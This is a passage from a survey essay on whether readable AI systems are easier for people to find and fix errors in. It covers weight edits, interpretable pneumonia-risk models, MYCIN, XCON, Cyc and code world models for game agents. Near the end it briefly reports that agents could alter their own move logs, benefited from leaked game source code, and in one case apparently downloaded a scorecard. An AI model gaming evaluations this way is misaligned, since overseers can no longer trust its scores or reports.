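Astra repaired Qwen's repetition without needing to know what Qwen had learned. The fault looked the same on every subject and came from a few places in the network, and the researchers could tell the repair had worked because the repetition became rarer. This kind of repair doesn't correct individual factual errors, just as freeing the hospital robot's jammed wheels restarts all its deliveries but doesn't stop it from going to the wrong floor for the pharmacy. Correcting the pharmacy's floor means changing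 that fact and whatever follows from it, so that the answer is right however the question is worded, without changing where the robot places the pathology lab.

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tried edits closer to this. They gave four leading language models the parameters of a 494-million-weight version of Qwen2.5 and 16 examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. The unedited Qwen2.5 model scored at most 3% on any task when the prompt contained no examples. In the runs that Claude Fable 5.1 completed, the edited model scored 88.5% on average, and the edits typically changed only 8,512 weights. Ordinary training on the same examples produced scores between 86.5% and 88.2%.

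People could also read many of the edits. A typical edit used a few units whose incoming weights detected the prompt's format and whose outgoing weights added what the task required. Skianis and Likas took 47 edits that changed few weights and applied only the part of each that they could read. This was enough to keep the accuracy in 37 cases.

But when the researchers phrased the same tasks as questions and answers, accuracy after Fable's edits fell to 13%. The unedited model still scored 89% on the new wording with the 16 examples in its prompt. The edits had tied the skill to a particular format. In a second round, the researchers showed the editing model four wordings and told it that all of them would count. Average accuracy across the wordings rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. The typical edit also grew to 8.7 million weights, which is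 too many to read easily.

Even the edits for capitals were closer to removing a fault than to changing a stored fact. The unedited model already named 97% of the capitals correctly when its prompt included examples. It already contained the facts and only had to identify the task from the prompt.

The researchers also gave Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, a list of questions without the answers. For arithmetic, it wrote circuits that were right for every new number the researchers tried, although one circuit ruined the edited model's ability to predict ordinary text. For capitals, antonyms and translations, there was no rule to write, so Gemini stored the answers it knew one at a time. The edited model answered every question on the list correctly, but at most 17% of the questions that weren't on it. A database could store the same answers, and a technician could read and change them without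 using another language model.

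## Whether people find and fix more errors in readable systems

A technician can correct a wrong capital city in a database in seconds, but only after someone notices the error. People overlook entries, misread them and stop checking once a system seems sensible. Researchers have studied this in experiments with volunteers, and the builders of several large rule bases described in detail how they tried to keep the rules correct.

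### An apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression model. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. With New York prices, each bathroom added $350,000 to the prediction and each square foot added $1,000.

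In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, on a screen that either displayed or hid the model's numbers. These four groups saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so they differed only in how the screen presented the model.

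For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The first ten apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The more unusual of these was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. Participants who were shown the model's numbers had the cause of this mistake on their screens.

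Showing the numbers helped people understand the model, and participants who saw the two-feature version with its numbers were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than participants who saw the eight-feature version with its numbers hidden, even though the model was more accurate than they were. On the three-bathroom apartment, participants who could see the numbers corrected the model less than those who couldn't.

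| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Correction of the model's mistake on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Smaller when people saw the numbers |
| 2 | 750 | Divided prices by ten, to match typical US homes | Smaller when people saw the numbers |
| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for people's own estimates before showing them the model | No significant difference |
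| 4 | 800 | Warned half the participants about unusual layouts | Smaller when people saw the numbers without a warning; no significant difference with one |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers drew people's attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants studied each apartment before the model appeared, which may be why showing the numbers did no harm. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, since a sentence pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the difference.

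In the first two experiments, the people who couldn't see the numbers may also have benefited from misunderstanding the model. They wrongly assumed it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed its prediction would be lower than it was. That low guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate, and it probably pulled the estimate down. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and people without a warning still did worse when they saw the numbers.

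Even eight numbers may have been too many. In the first two experiments, the participants who saw all eight were less accurate about prices than the other groups with a model and had trouble guessing what the model would predict. The researchers had not planned to test for this pattern, but it appeared in both experiments.

These results don't show that hiding a model's workings is a good way to catch its mistakes. The simplest remedy is to keep the numbers available and direct people's attention to the cases where those numbers are likely to matter. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual when they wrote their warning, whereas a real system would need to detect them.

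The participants were also members of the public who spent a short time with one small model. They could change only their own estimates, so they could not correct the model by, for example, adding a rule about the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who are responsible for a model and have months to read it and experts to ask might do much better.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

Researchers on a project in the mid-1990s had that kind of time. They wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method with one weight per feature. (AUC is the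 chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

The project was also testing a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but the researchers noticed that one of its rules linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the rule was probably a true pattern in the data.

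Asthmatic patients with pneumonia died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose 20% of these patients would die with ordinary care, but only 5% with intensive care. If nearly all of them receive intensive care, the records will show a death rate of about 5%. In the data that Caruana and colleagues later used, 10.86% of all patients died, so a learning program would associate asthma with lower risk. If a hospital sent asthmatics home on that basis, their death rate would rise back towards 20%.

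The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they decided not to use the networks on real patients because they had no good way to find out what else was wrong. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The rule program was useful even though nobody planned to rely on its predictions, because it revealed a fault in the data that affected every model trained on them.

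Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It calculates risk as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, E[y] is the predicted chance of death, and g converts that chance into a score that can be added up. β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve giving the contribution of one feature, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, and people can read it as a heat map. The model had 46 features and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor could look through the whole model in 56 graphs.

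One of the graphs showed asthma lowering the risk. Caruana and colleagues say this can be repaired by deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Because the model adds its terms together, changing this graph shifts every asthmatic patient's score by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged. Editing a large network's weights doesn't guarantee that the effects will be limited in this way.

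Repairing the model still requires a judgement that can't be made from the data. Deleting the asthma graph removes asthma's effect on the predicted risk, although the doctors thought asthma was dangerous. To redraw the graph, somebody has to decide how much asthma would raise the risk without intensive care, and the records contain very few asthma patients who didn't receive it.

Fixing one graph may also leave the same mistake in others. The model predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and proposed to remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed it. Until those terms were corrected, an asthmatic patient with chronic lung disease would still get too low a score, even with the asthma graph repaired.

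Some graphs make sense only to a reader who knows how the hospital recorded its data. The heart rate graph is high at both ends and has no information about rates between 40 and 120, because the records contain no values in that range. The hospital entered a zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or not measured, and a reader who didn't know this would mistake the zeros for actual heart rates.

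The right correction also depends on what the model is for. The slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describe the same pneumonia model as good for health insurance but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they usually receive, and the original graph shows this correctly. The slides also show how to fix a problem in the age curve above 100 without redrawing it by hand, by forcing the curve to move in only one direction.

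The asthma rule is the best-known case of readability leading to a correction, and it is convincing. But the evidence comes from researchers who developed the method, and they reported only the faults they found, so we don't know how many they missed. The rule was also unusually easy to question, since anyone who has heard of asthma would find it odd. The same readers might have missed a false rule that sounded plausible.

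This would be harder with a larger model. Caruana and colleagues also applied the method to hospital readmissions, using data with thousands of attributes, and judged that the model was still intelligible. At a minute per graph, reading the pneumonia model's 56 graphs would take about an hour, but reading 3,000 would take 50 hours, so a doctor would need to know which ones to check first.

### Asking MYCIN for its reasons

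In the 1970s, Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS, a program that helped an expert trace a wrong answer back to the rule that caused it. It worked with MYCIN, an expert system that used if-then rules to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number indicating how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion.

Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, gives a full transcript of one correction, which goes roughly like this:

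1. MYCIN concludes that a patient's infection is probably due to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, are missing.
2. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that led to *Pseudomonas*. One of its conditions is that the organism's broader category is unknown. The expert says that the rule is correct, but that MYCIN should have been able to work out the category.
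3. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that could have supplied the category and marks the conditions that failed. The expert says that both rules are correct and were right to fail, so a rule must be missing.
4. The expert types a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS translates it into code and back into English, and the expert corrects the translation.
5. TEIRESIAS compares the new rule with similar ones. Most of them also mention where the organism entered the body, so it offers to add that condition, and the expert agrees.
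6. TEIRESIAS runs the case again, and all three errors are gone.

A single missing rule had caused all three errors. Once MYCIN could infer the category, the *Pseudomonas* rule no longer applied, and another rule used the category to identify *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* as likely. Someone who saw only MYCIN's answers might have written three separate patches, which could have caused errors for other patients.

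The expert also never had to read the whole rule base. TEIRESIAS displayed three existing rules and prompted the expert about each one. Davis argued that this helps experts state what they know, because answering "What should I know about the patient?" is much harder than saying what the program missed in a particular case.

But the demonstration was easier than most real corrections. Davis had created the error by deleting one rule, so the expert could be confident that the remaining rules were correct and that one new rule would be enough. The expert in the transcript also appears to be Davis, since TEIRESIAS addresses the user as "Dr. Davis". Davis acknowledged that working on one rule at a time suits the later stages of building a rule base, when most of the rules already exist. If the existing rules are wrong, the comparison in step 5 can lead an expert to repeat the same mistakes.

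*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in a book on the MYCIN project, reports that the collaborating infectious disease specialists never routinely used the whole TEIRESIAS program, although the project considered it a successful experiment. Normally, a specialist told an engineer what to change, the engineer edited the rules, and the two of them tried the new version on more patients.

The engineer also ran MYCIN on a library of old cases overnight and looked for advice that had changed. This was necessary because reading a rule doesn't show everything it will affect. Davis wrote that working out how a new or altered rule affects all the others was a difficult problem that TEIRESIAS had barely addressed. Truth maintenance can list the conclusions that depended on a withdrawn belief, but it can't determine whether a new rule will lead to bad advice for a patient nobody has tried it on.

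MYCIN's rules were less independent than the project's original plan had assumed, and experts could not always add one without looking at others. Some experts choosing a certainty factor, for example, wanted to see similar rules first so that they could judge whether the new evidence was stronger or weaker. Experts also sometimes needed to know how MYCIN combined its rules in order to predict what a new rule would do, though the planners had assumed they could ignore this.

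A rule could also be legible but puzzling. Davis recalls that experts on the project were occasionally astonished by a rule that seemed to make little sense, and wondered why anyone had added it. TEIRESIAS therefore prompted users for a reason whenever they added or changed a rule, and stored it with the author's name, the date and the case that had led to the change.

*Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's final chapter, explains that the rules themselves were not enough because MYCIN used the same format for definitions, causes, statistical correlations and coincidences at one hospital. "Streptomycin can cause deafness" and "meningitis outbreaks are correlated with crowded living conditions" would look like the same kind of rule, although only the first describes what would happen if a doctor intervened. The asthma rule had the same problem. Readers could see that asthma was associated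 with a lower risk, but they needed doctors to tell them that the treatment was the reason.

A rule base could also include the causes. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explain in *Expert Systems* that most builders of the time left them out for the sake of speed. Programs that reasoned from first principles took such small steps that they were usually too slow for large practical problems. Builders instead stored experts' ready-made tactics, which ran quickly but omitted much of the reasoning behind them.

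Doctors never used MYCIN on hospital wards, even though its decisions did very well in tests. Its builders stopped work on the infectious disease rules in 1978. Its history therefore offers much evidence about how experts add and repair rules during development, but none about whether busy doctors would have caught its mistakes.

### XCON and the cost of keeping rules correct

XCON did go into daily use at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. Customers could combine the parts of DEC's machines in many ways, and some orders contained parts that wouldn't work together or left out essential ones. XCON took over checking the orders from technical editors, who had done it by hand. It also added missing parts and planned where each component should go in the cabinets. John McDermott (not the McDermott who complained about misleading names) designed it at Carnegie Mellon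 University.

*Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* says that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95–98%, and that it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. If that accuracy held for all 80,000 orders, XCON got between 1,600 and 4,000 of them wrong, which gave its maintainers many errors to trace.

XCON arrived at DEC in 1980 with about 750 rules. Polit, one of the company's AI developers, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that DEC gave the job of maintaining the rules to a group made up mostly of its own engineers, who knew the company's computers but generally had little experience of AI. None of them knew OPS-4, the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over the program.

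By then it had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC eventually set up a training programme for maintainers, with a 14-week course followed by nine months of supervised work. The engineers already knew the subject well but still needed roughly a year of preparation, which is evidence against the claim, sometimes made, that any expert in the subject can read and correct rules.

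Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON's rule base had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 changed rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. With 750 rules, there are 280,875 pairs in which one rule might affect the other. With 6,200 rules, about eight times as many, there are about 19.2 million pairs, or 68 times as many. Most of these pairs don't interact, but someone who changes a rule has to know which ones do. Minsky had warned about this problem, and it explains how a rule base can become difficult to correct even though each rule remains readable.

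Much of the work behind the 3,100 changes to XCON was adding rules for the new components DEC kept introducing, not correcting mistakes. Rules had an advantage over training here, because an engineer could write a rule from a new disk drive's specifications, whereas a network would have needed examples of orders that nobody had placed yet.

DEC responded by developing RIME, a rule language intended to make the program easier to maintain, and began writing XCON's successor in it. The company kept its knowledge in readable rules but concluded that the old way of organising them no longer worked. XCON's history shows that a large rule base can take a lot of work to correct, but not that a neural network doing the same job would have taken less.

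### Cyc and knowledge that everyone has

XCON's maintainers had to learn about computer cabinets and a special programming language. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense, such as the fact that people who die stay dead. Almost anybody can tell whether such a statement is true, so finding mistakes should require less expertise. But reading each statement still takes time, and Cyc grew to contain millions of them.

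Checking statements one at a time would also miss errors that arise only when several statements combine. Lenat's team accepted that it could not keep all the knowledge consistent, so it divided the knowledge into contexts, called microtheories. Statements had to agree within a context but could conflict across contexts. For example, vampires can be real in a context about a novel but not in one about biology. Like de Kleer's labels, this limits how far a contradiction can spread, but a statement in the wrong context can produce a wrong answer even though it looks correct to a reader.

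Lenat hoped that enough hand-written knowledge would let Cyc learn most of the rest itself. He pursued the plan for about 40 years, and as of 2025 there was no sign that it would lead to general intelligence. That failure is evidence mainly about Cyc's capability, and much less about whether people could find and fix its errors, because a system can contain many correct, readable statements and still lack most of what it needs to act intelligently.

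## Whether learned programs stay readable and correctable in harder worlds

Lenat's team entered Cyc's knowledge by hand. A language model can now write rules that would explain what happens in a game and revise them when they fail. The result is a code world model, an executable program that predicts what each action will do. Code world models are the most direct test of whether a system can learn from experience and keep what it learned in an explicit form. They work very well in games with exact rules. There is much less evidence that they work when the system observes the world through cameras, facts are hidden, outcomes depend on chance, or nobody knows the rules.

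### How a failed prediction repairs a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe an agent that learns an unfamiliar game in five steps:

1. A language model writes a program that takes the current observation and an action and predicts the next observation.
2. Software runs the program on every action recorded so far and lists the predictions that were wrong.
3. The model revises the program and runs the check again.
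4. A search procedure looks for a series of actions that reaches a goal inside the program, which uses up no moves in the real game.
5. The agent carries out the plan one action at a time. At the first wrong prediction, the software cancels the rest of the plan and gives the unexpected result to the model as a counterexample.

Suppose the player in a grid game starts at column 0 of row 3. The agent presses "right" twice, and the player moves to column 1 and then column 2. The model writes this rule:

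`if action == "right": x = x + 1`

The next cell is dark. The agent presses "right" again, and the program predicts column 3, but the player stays in column 2. The model repairs the line:

`if action == "right" and (x + 1, y) not in walls: x = x + 1`

The new rule reproduces all three moves, and the search no longer returns routes through dark cells. The repair takes only one line because the program already lists dark cells under the name "walls". Without that list, the model would first have to write code to find the dark cells in the picture.

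A different repair fits the record equally well:

`if action == "right" and x < 2: x = x + 1`

Under this rule, the player can't go past column 2 in any row. Rerunning the recorded moves can't show which rule is right. But a person who reads the two lines can see how they differ, and that moving right from column 2 in a row with no dark cell would show which one is right.

Checking the whole history also catches repairs that break something else. When Zeng and colleagues removed this check from their agent in one game, a revision meant to identify the active piece improved predictions on the current level, but the program's agreement with the full record fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Someone who edits a neural network can run the same kind of test, but a failed test doesn't identify a line of code to fix.

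The approach goes back to two systems, WorldCoder (2024) and PoE-World (2025), both summarised in *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). In WorldCoder, a language model wrote one program for the whole world. PoE-World combined many small programs and could handle Atari games. Both started from a ready-made list of the objects in the world.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 does not give an agent such a list, the rules or the goal. The benchmark has 25 public games with several levels each, which the agent sees as a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. An agent that finishes a level scores 100 × (h/a)², up to a limit, where h is the number of actions people typically need on their first try and a is the number the agent used. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores only 25, so testing ideas inside a program instead of in the game helps its score.

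*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reported in May that an agent writing and checking Python models solved 15 of the 25 games and scored 58.12%. By September, Zeng and colleagues had reached 99.2% with Claude Fable 5, which scored 58.7% in an ordinary coding tool. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) reported 100% with Claude Opus 5, though in final replays after practice on the same games. Some of the language models were released after the games, so they may have been trained on material about them.

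These scores don't show whether the program made the difference. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared agents that had to describe the game in text with agents that also had to maintain a program. All of them could write throwaway scripts. Across four combinations of model and effort, requiring a program changed the score by −0.62, +4.05, −7.69 and −2.81 points. Agents that also had to simplify their program and reproduce the record exactly scored highest in all four, sometimes narrowly. They also received templates and testing tools, so the exact check may not explain all of the improvement.

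Zeng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. On the ten hardest games, replacing their agent's program with prose cut its score from 72.9% to 58.8%. In one game level, the prose agent kept going back over how the pieces connected and needed 1,219 actions, while the agent with a program listed the possible arrangements and needed 279.

The two results are easier to reconcile if the benefit comes mostly from what software can do with a program. In Zeng and colleagues' agent, software used the program to check the record, search for plans and stop bad ones. Removing any one of these uses while keeping the program lowered the score to between 52.4% and 62.3%, about as low as switching to prose did. A program helps an inspector in a similar way. People can also read and correct a world model written in prose, but software can't run it to find its errors.

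### Programs that the player does not follow

A readable program helps an inspector only if the agent acts on it. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared four ways of maintaining a program, each with Claude Opus 4.8 as the player. Its prediction figures cover only the moves before which the program ran successfully.

| Who maintains the program | Score | Next screens predicted correctly | Completed levels predicted |
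|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no program) | 79.07 | – | – |
| The player | 85.36 | 13.9% | 21.1% |
| A separate model-builder, when the player asks | 88.49 | 16.2% | 20.0% |
| A separate model-builder, after every failed check | 83.07 | 88.1% | 77.7% |

The highest-scoring agent's program predicted most screens incorrectly. Automatic repair made the program far more accurate but lowered the score, perhaps because it used up much of the budget. Five of the games with automatic repair stopped when they reached the limit on language model calls.

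In the best-scoring run, the player made 10,354 moves. The model-builder's reports recommended an action 68 times, and the player took exactly that action 35 times. The player may have used the program in other ways too, but most of its moves can't have come from these recommendations. Li and colleagues would ask whether the program was "causal", since correcting a line that the player never consults won't change what the player does.

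Stronger models followed the advice more often. GPT-5.6 Sol took 634 of 644 recommended actions and Claude Opus 5 took 109 of 129, and both scored 100. The recommendations they followed made up only about 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's moves and 2% of Claude Opus 5's.

Wu's agent ties its moves to the program more tightly. Before each ordinary move, software requests a prediction from the program and cancels the plan if the prediction proves wrong. But the program may leave cells out of its prediction. If it predicts nothing, the move goes ahead and is labeled "unverified" in the log. A mistaken plan can therefore continue, though a reader of the log can see which moves were not checked.

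### Facts that the screen does not show

A program can be correct about everything on the screen and still contain a guess. Lehmann and colleagues give the example of a game with a hidden limit on moves, M, and a bar of 64 cells that shrinks as the player uses them up. After n moves, the number of lit cells is

round(64 × (M − n)/M).

If one move shortens the bar from 64 cells to 63, the move limit M could be anything from 43 to 127, and a program with any of these 85 values would pass every check. If the second move leaves 61 cells, nine values remain, from 43 to 51. A person who reads "M = 50" in the program can't tell from that line that it was one of nine possibilities. An agent that trusts it may run out of moves seven steps earlier than it planned for, because the true limit could be 43.

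This is the problem Doyle tried to solve by recording the reasons for each belief. Wu's agent must mark its claims as checked or assumed in a notebook. The agent in *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) keeps notes on the observations behind each hypothesis, the explanations it has abandoned and the questions still open. With these notes, it needed fewer actions and fewer rounds of revision early in a game. But a language model maintains the notes, so they lack the guarantee that a truth maintenance system provides.

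Worlds described in text often leave facts hidden. A household simulation may report that a drawer is closed without listing its contents. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs for seven text worlds, including mazes, a web shop, the word game Wordle and household tasks. Each program predicts how an action changes its record of the world, then corrects that record when the real description arrives. In one maze, the program lost its record of which walls were visible whenever a move was blocked, and the repair made it keep that record.

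A language model can revise a program until it fits only the examples it was given. Bai and colleagues therefore accepted a repair only if it reduced errors on recordings not used to write the program. Errors on these recordings fell by 78.6% when Qwen3-Coder wrote the repairs, but by only 11.8% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

When agents used these programs to look one step ahead, they completed 76.4% of tasks on average. They completed 75.7% when a language model made the predictions, 74.4% with no predictions, and 63.5% with a neural network trained to predict the next description. The program's advantage over the language model was just 0.7 percentage points, and it varied by world. On household tasks, agents with the program succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 17.5% for agents with no predictions.

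The neural network did worst on tasks although its predictions matched the real wording best, scoring 0.85 compared with the program's 0.57. Giving the program a table of exact sentences to copy, as Bai and colleagues did, raised its wording score to 0.69 but lowered its task success to 72.9%. On average, more than half of the program's remaining errors arose when it put its representation of the world into words. An inspector who counts failed predictions could therefore spend much time on correct rules whose output is badly worded.

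Bai and colleagues contrast their programs with WALL-E (2025), which maintains a set of rules as an agent acts. They group WALL-E with systems that leave the logic of how the world changes in weights, prompts or memories, where that logic is harder to inspect.

### When a wrong prediction is not a mistake

Randomness makes learned programs harder to correct because one failed prediction no longer proves a rule wrong. If a zombie steps towards the player four times out of five, even a correct program that always predicts that step will be wrong one time in five.

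Khan and colleagues' system, OneLife, deals with this by predicting probabilities. It learns from a single episode of a survival game, without being told what the goal is. A language model writes many small laws, each with a condition for when it applies and a prediction. A numerical procedure then gives each law a weight according to how well it explains what happened. The probability of an outcome v is proportional to

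φ₁(v)^θ₁ × φ₂(v)^θ₂ × …,

where φ is the probability that each relevant law gives to v, and θ is that law's weight.

Suppose one law gives the zombie an 80% chance of stepping left, towards the player, and a 20% chance of stepping right. A second law, that zombies keep moving in the same direction, gives 30% and 70%. If both weights are 1, the products are 0.24 and 0.14, so the chance of a step left is 63%. Lowering the second law's weight to 0.5 raises that chance to 72%.

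Both laws are easy to read, but neither gives the prediction on its own. A person who corrects the first law may have to refit both weights. Distributed storage causes some of the same trouble, but here it is limited to laws about the same thing. Correcting a law about zombies doesn't affect the law that a pickaxe requires wood.

In a test that mixed the true next state with impossible ones, OneLife ranked the true state first only 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% when Khan and colleagues fitted the weights with PoE-World's method and 8.5% for guessing. But in all three planning tests it picked the better of two plans, for example making a sword before fighting zombies. The game supplied its complete state as text, so OneLife didn't have to deal with hidden facts or pictures.

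### From pixels to named things

A program that works with objects needs something to find them in an image. Wu's agent uses code to search the coloured cells for each object. This works because the images are simple, but the agent can still miss evidence that its recordings leave out. In one game, it failed to solve the last level in 19 sessions when it had only the still screen after each move. When Wu also saved the animation between screens, the agent noticed how an object changed direction and solved the level. The sessions shared notes and Wu ran no matched comparison, so the animation may not have been the only reason the agent succeeded.

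Photographs and video usually require a learned component. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) describes a program that is learned from structured records and gets the current state from graphs of the objects in each image. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state of the world in code, and a neural network turns that state into video. A person could correct a fact in that code, but the network might still draw it wrongly.

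Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, wrote the rules themselves and trained a network to recognise what the rules refer to. They used two games drawn as images, one in which the player slides over ice until something stops it and one in which the player opens a door and avoids lava. The training labels covered only facts about the whole episode, such as whether the player reached the goal, and not where anything was.

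One of Andreoni and colleagues' rules says that if the player tries to move right and stays put, the cell on the right is a wall. Training on this rule is meant to teach the network to recognise walls. But the network can also satisfy the rule by detecting no player in any cell, because then the "if" part is never true. They had to stop training from adjusting the network's outputs for the "if" part. Reading the rule would not have revealed the problem, because the mistake was in what the network classified as a player.

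Their system recognised objects much more accurately than both a purely neural world model and another system that combined rules with a network. It also planned more reliably, including in altered versions of the game. The researchers can replace the rules without changing the network, for example to handle a door that opens and closes by itself. This demonstrates a correctable design well, but the games are deterministic, everything in them is visible, and people supplied every rule.

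### Rules that people supply and rules that nobody has

When people know a system's rules, a language model can turn those rules into code without learning from experience. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, tried this with three small simulations, including a queue of patients waiting for treatment. The resulting programs got all 20 steps right in all 24 runs. A language model that predicted each step itself did so in none of its 24 runs. Errors compound, so a predictor that is right 95% of the time on each step has only a 36% chance of getting 20 steps in a row right.

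The programs also correctly answered every question about situations far outside the usual range, while a neural network trained on 10,000 examples got none right. The comparison gives the programs an advantage, because their author had the rules that the network had to infer.

Schwoebel and colleagues use "verified" to mean only that a program runs, keeps to constraints that people declared and, optionally, passes a review by a second language model. When a weaker model wrote the code, every program passed, but none was correct in every branch. The checks also can't catch a mistake in the declared rules. If someone declared that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, the program would apply that rule perfectly at every step.

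Most of the worlds in these experiments are software, so a program that describes them exactly already exists, and the repair loop has to find one that behaves the same way. Nobody knows whether a compact program exists for how patients respond to treatment or how guests behave at a wedding. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that programs are verifiable but that people have to build them separately for each environment. The experiments therefore don't test Byrnes's claim that a model of the whole world would contain too many things without names, but they weaken the older objection that nobody can learn a useful program from experience.

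### How easily the programs can be changed

Many of these papers recommend code because people can inspect and edit it, but their main experiments measure how well programs predict and how well agents play. In the repair loops, language models rather than people make the corrections, so successful repairs are only indirect evidence that a technician could correct the programs.

Courtis and colleagues came closer by measuring how far a change spreads through a program. Using one game, they altered a single mechanic, added new objects or changed a rule that applied everywhere. They counted how many lines and functions the language model changed and how much of the program it rewrote. When only one mechanic changed, a flexible layout needed fewer edits than one big function or a strict division by type of object. The advantage shrank when new levels brought new mechanics, because those affected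 several types of object.

The strict division also predicted new situations worst, although it looks the tidiest. Many effects involve two objects, such as a player and a door, and belong to neither. When the language model had sorted objects into the wrong types early on, fixing the mistake took a lot of work. DEC's engineers had similar trouble changing XCON's rules. These results measure how much work a change made for a language model, not whether a person could find the right line.

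Shorter programs should be easier to read, and they may also perform better. Rodionov's controller repeatedly prompted some agents to replace special cases with shared rules. This raised their scores by 3.39 to 8.38 points in three of four settings, but lowered them by 2.94 points in the weakest setting. The result slightly supports Ruthenis's idea that searching for short descriptions produces well-organised ones, although the prompts didn't set a target length. Rodionov's templates also let an agent paint over a visual detail it couldn't explain, but the software issued a warning each time, which would give an inspector a good place to start.

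Wu describes a correction to the software around the world model. A bug prevented the agent from restarting any game it had already won, so it didn't use better plans saved on disk. The bug was visible in the log of individual events but not in the scores, so a readable log was more useful here than a readable model. After the fix, one game's score rose from 84 to 100 and another's from 92 to 100.

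### A readable program with an unreadable author

A neural network writes these programs, and nobody can read how it decides what to write. In one of Rodionov's games, an agent that had to pass the exact check scored 4.76, although the same design scored between 47.62 and 100 in the other three settings. Rodionov calls this tunnel vision, and had earlier suggested that agents commit to a wrong model too soon and keep refining it. A person could find the wrong rule in such a program, but the code wouldn't show why the network kept the rule or whether the network would repeat the mistake in the next game.

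This matters less when the record is good enough to rule out wrong programs, because a bad patch then fails the check regardless of why the network proposed it. When several programs fit the record, as with the wall and the column limit, the network's learned tendencies determine which one the agent uses, and these may include memorized details of other games. The check also works only if the record hasn't been altered. Wu's agent is not supposed to edit its log of past moves, but the file system doesn't prevent it. Agents have broken other rules of this kind. One of Wu's perfect scores was invalid because the game's source code had leaked to the agent, and one of Rodionov's early agents appears to have downloaded a scorecard from the web.

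The check can also work against a person who makes a correction. Suppose the hospital's robot has learned a program from a year of deliveries, all to a pharmacy on floor 3. The pharmacy moves to floor 5, and a technician changes the line that gives its location. When the software replays the old deliveries, the new line gets every one of them wrong, so the language model may change it back. To prevent this, the technician also has to mark those records as out of date or add the date of the move to the rule.

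## What a readable design costs in capability

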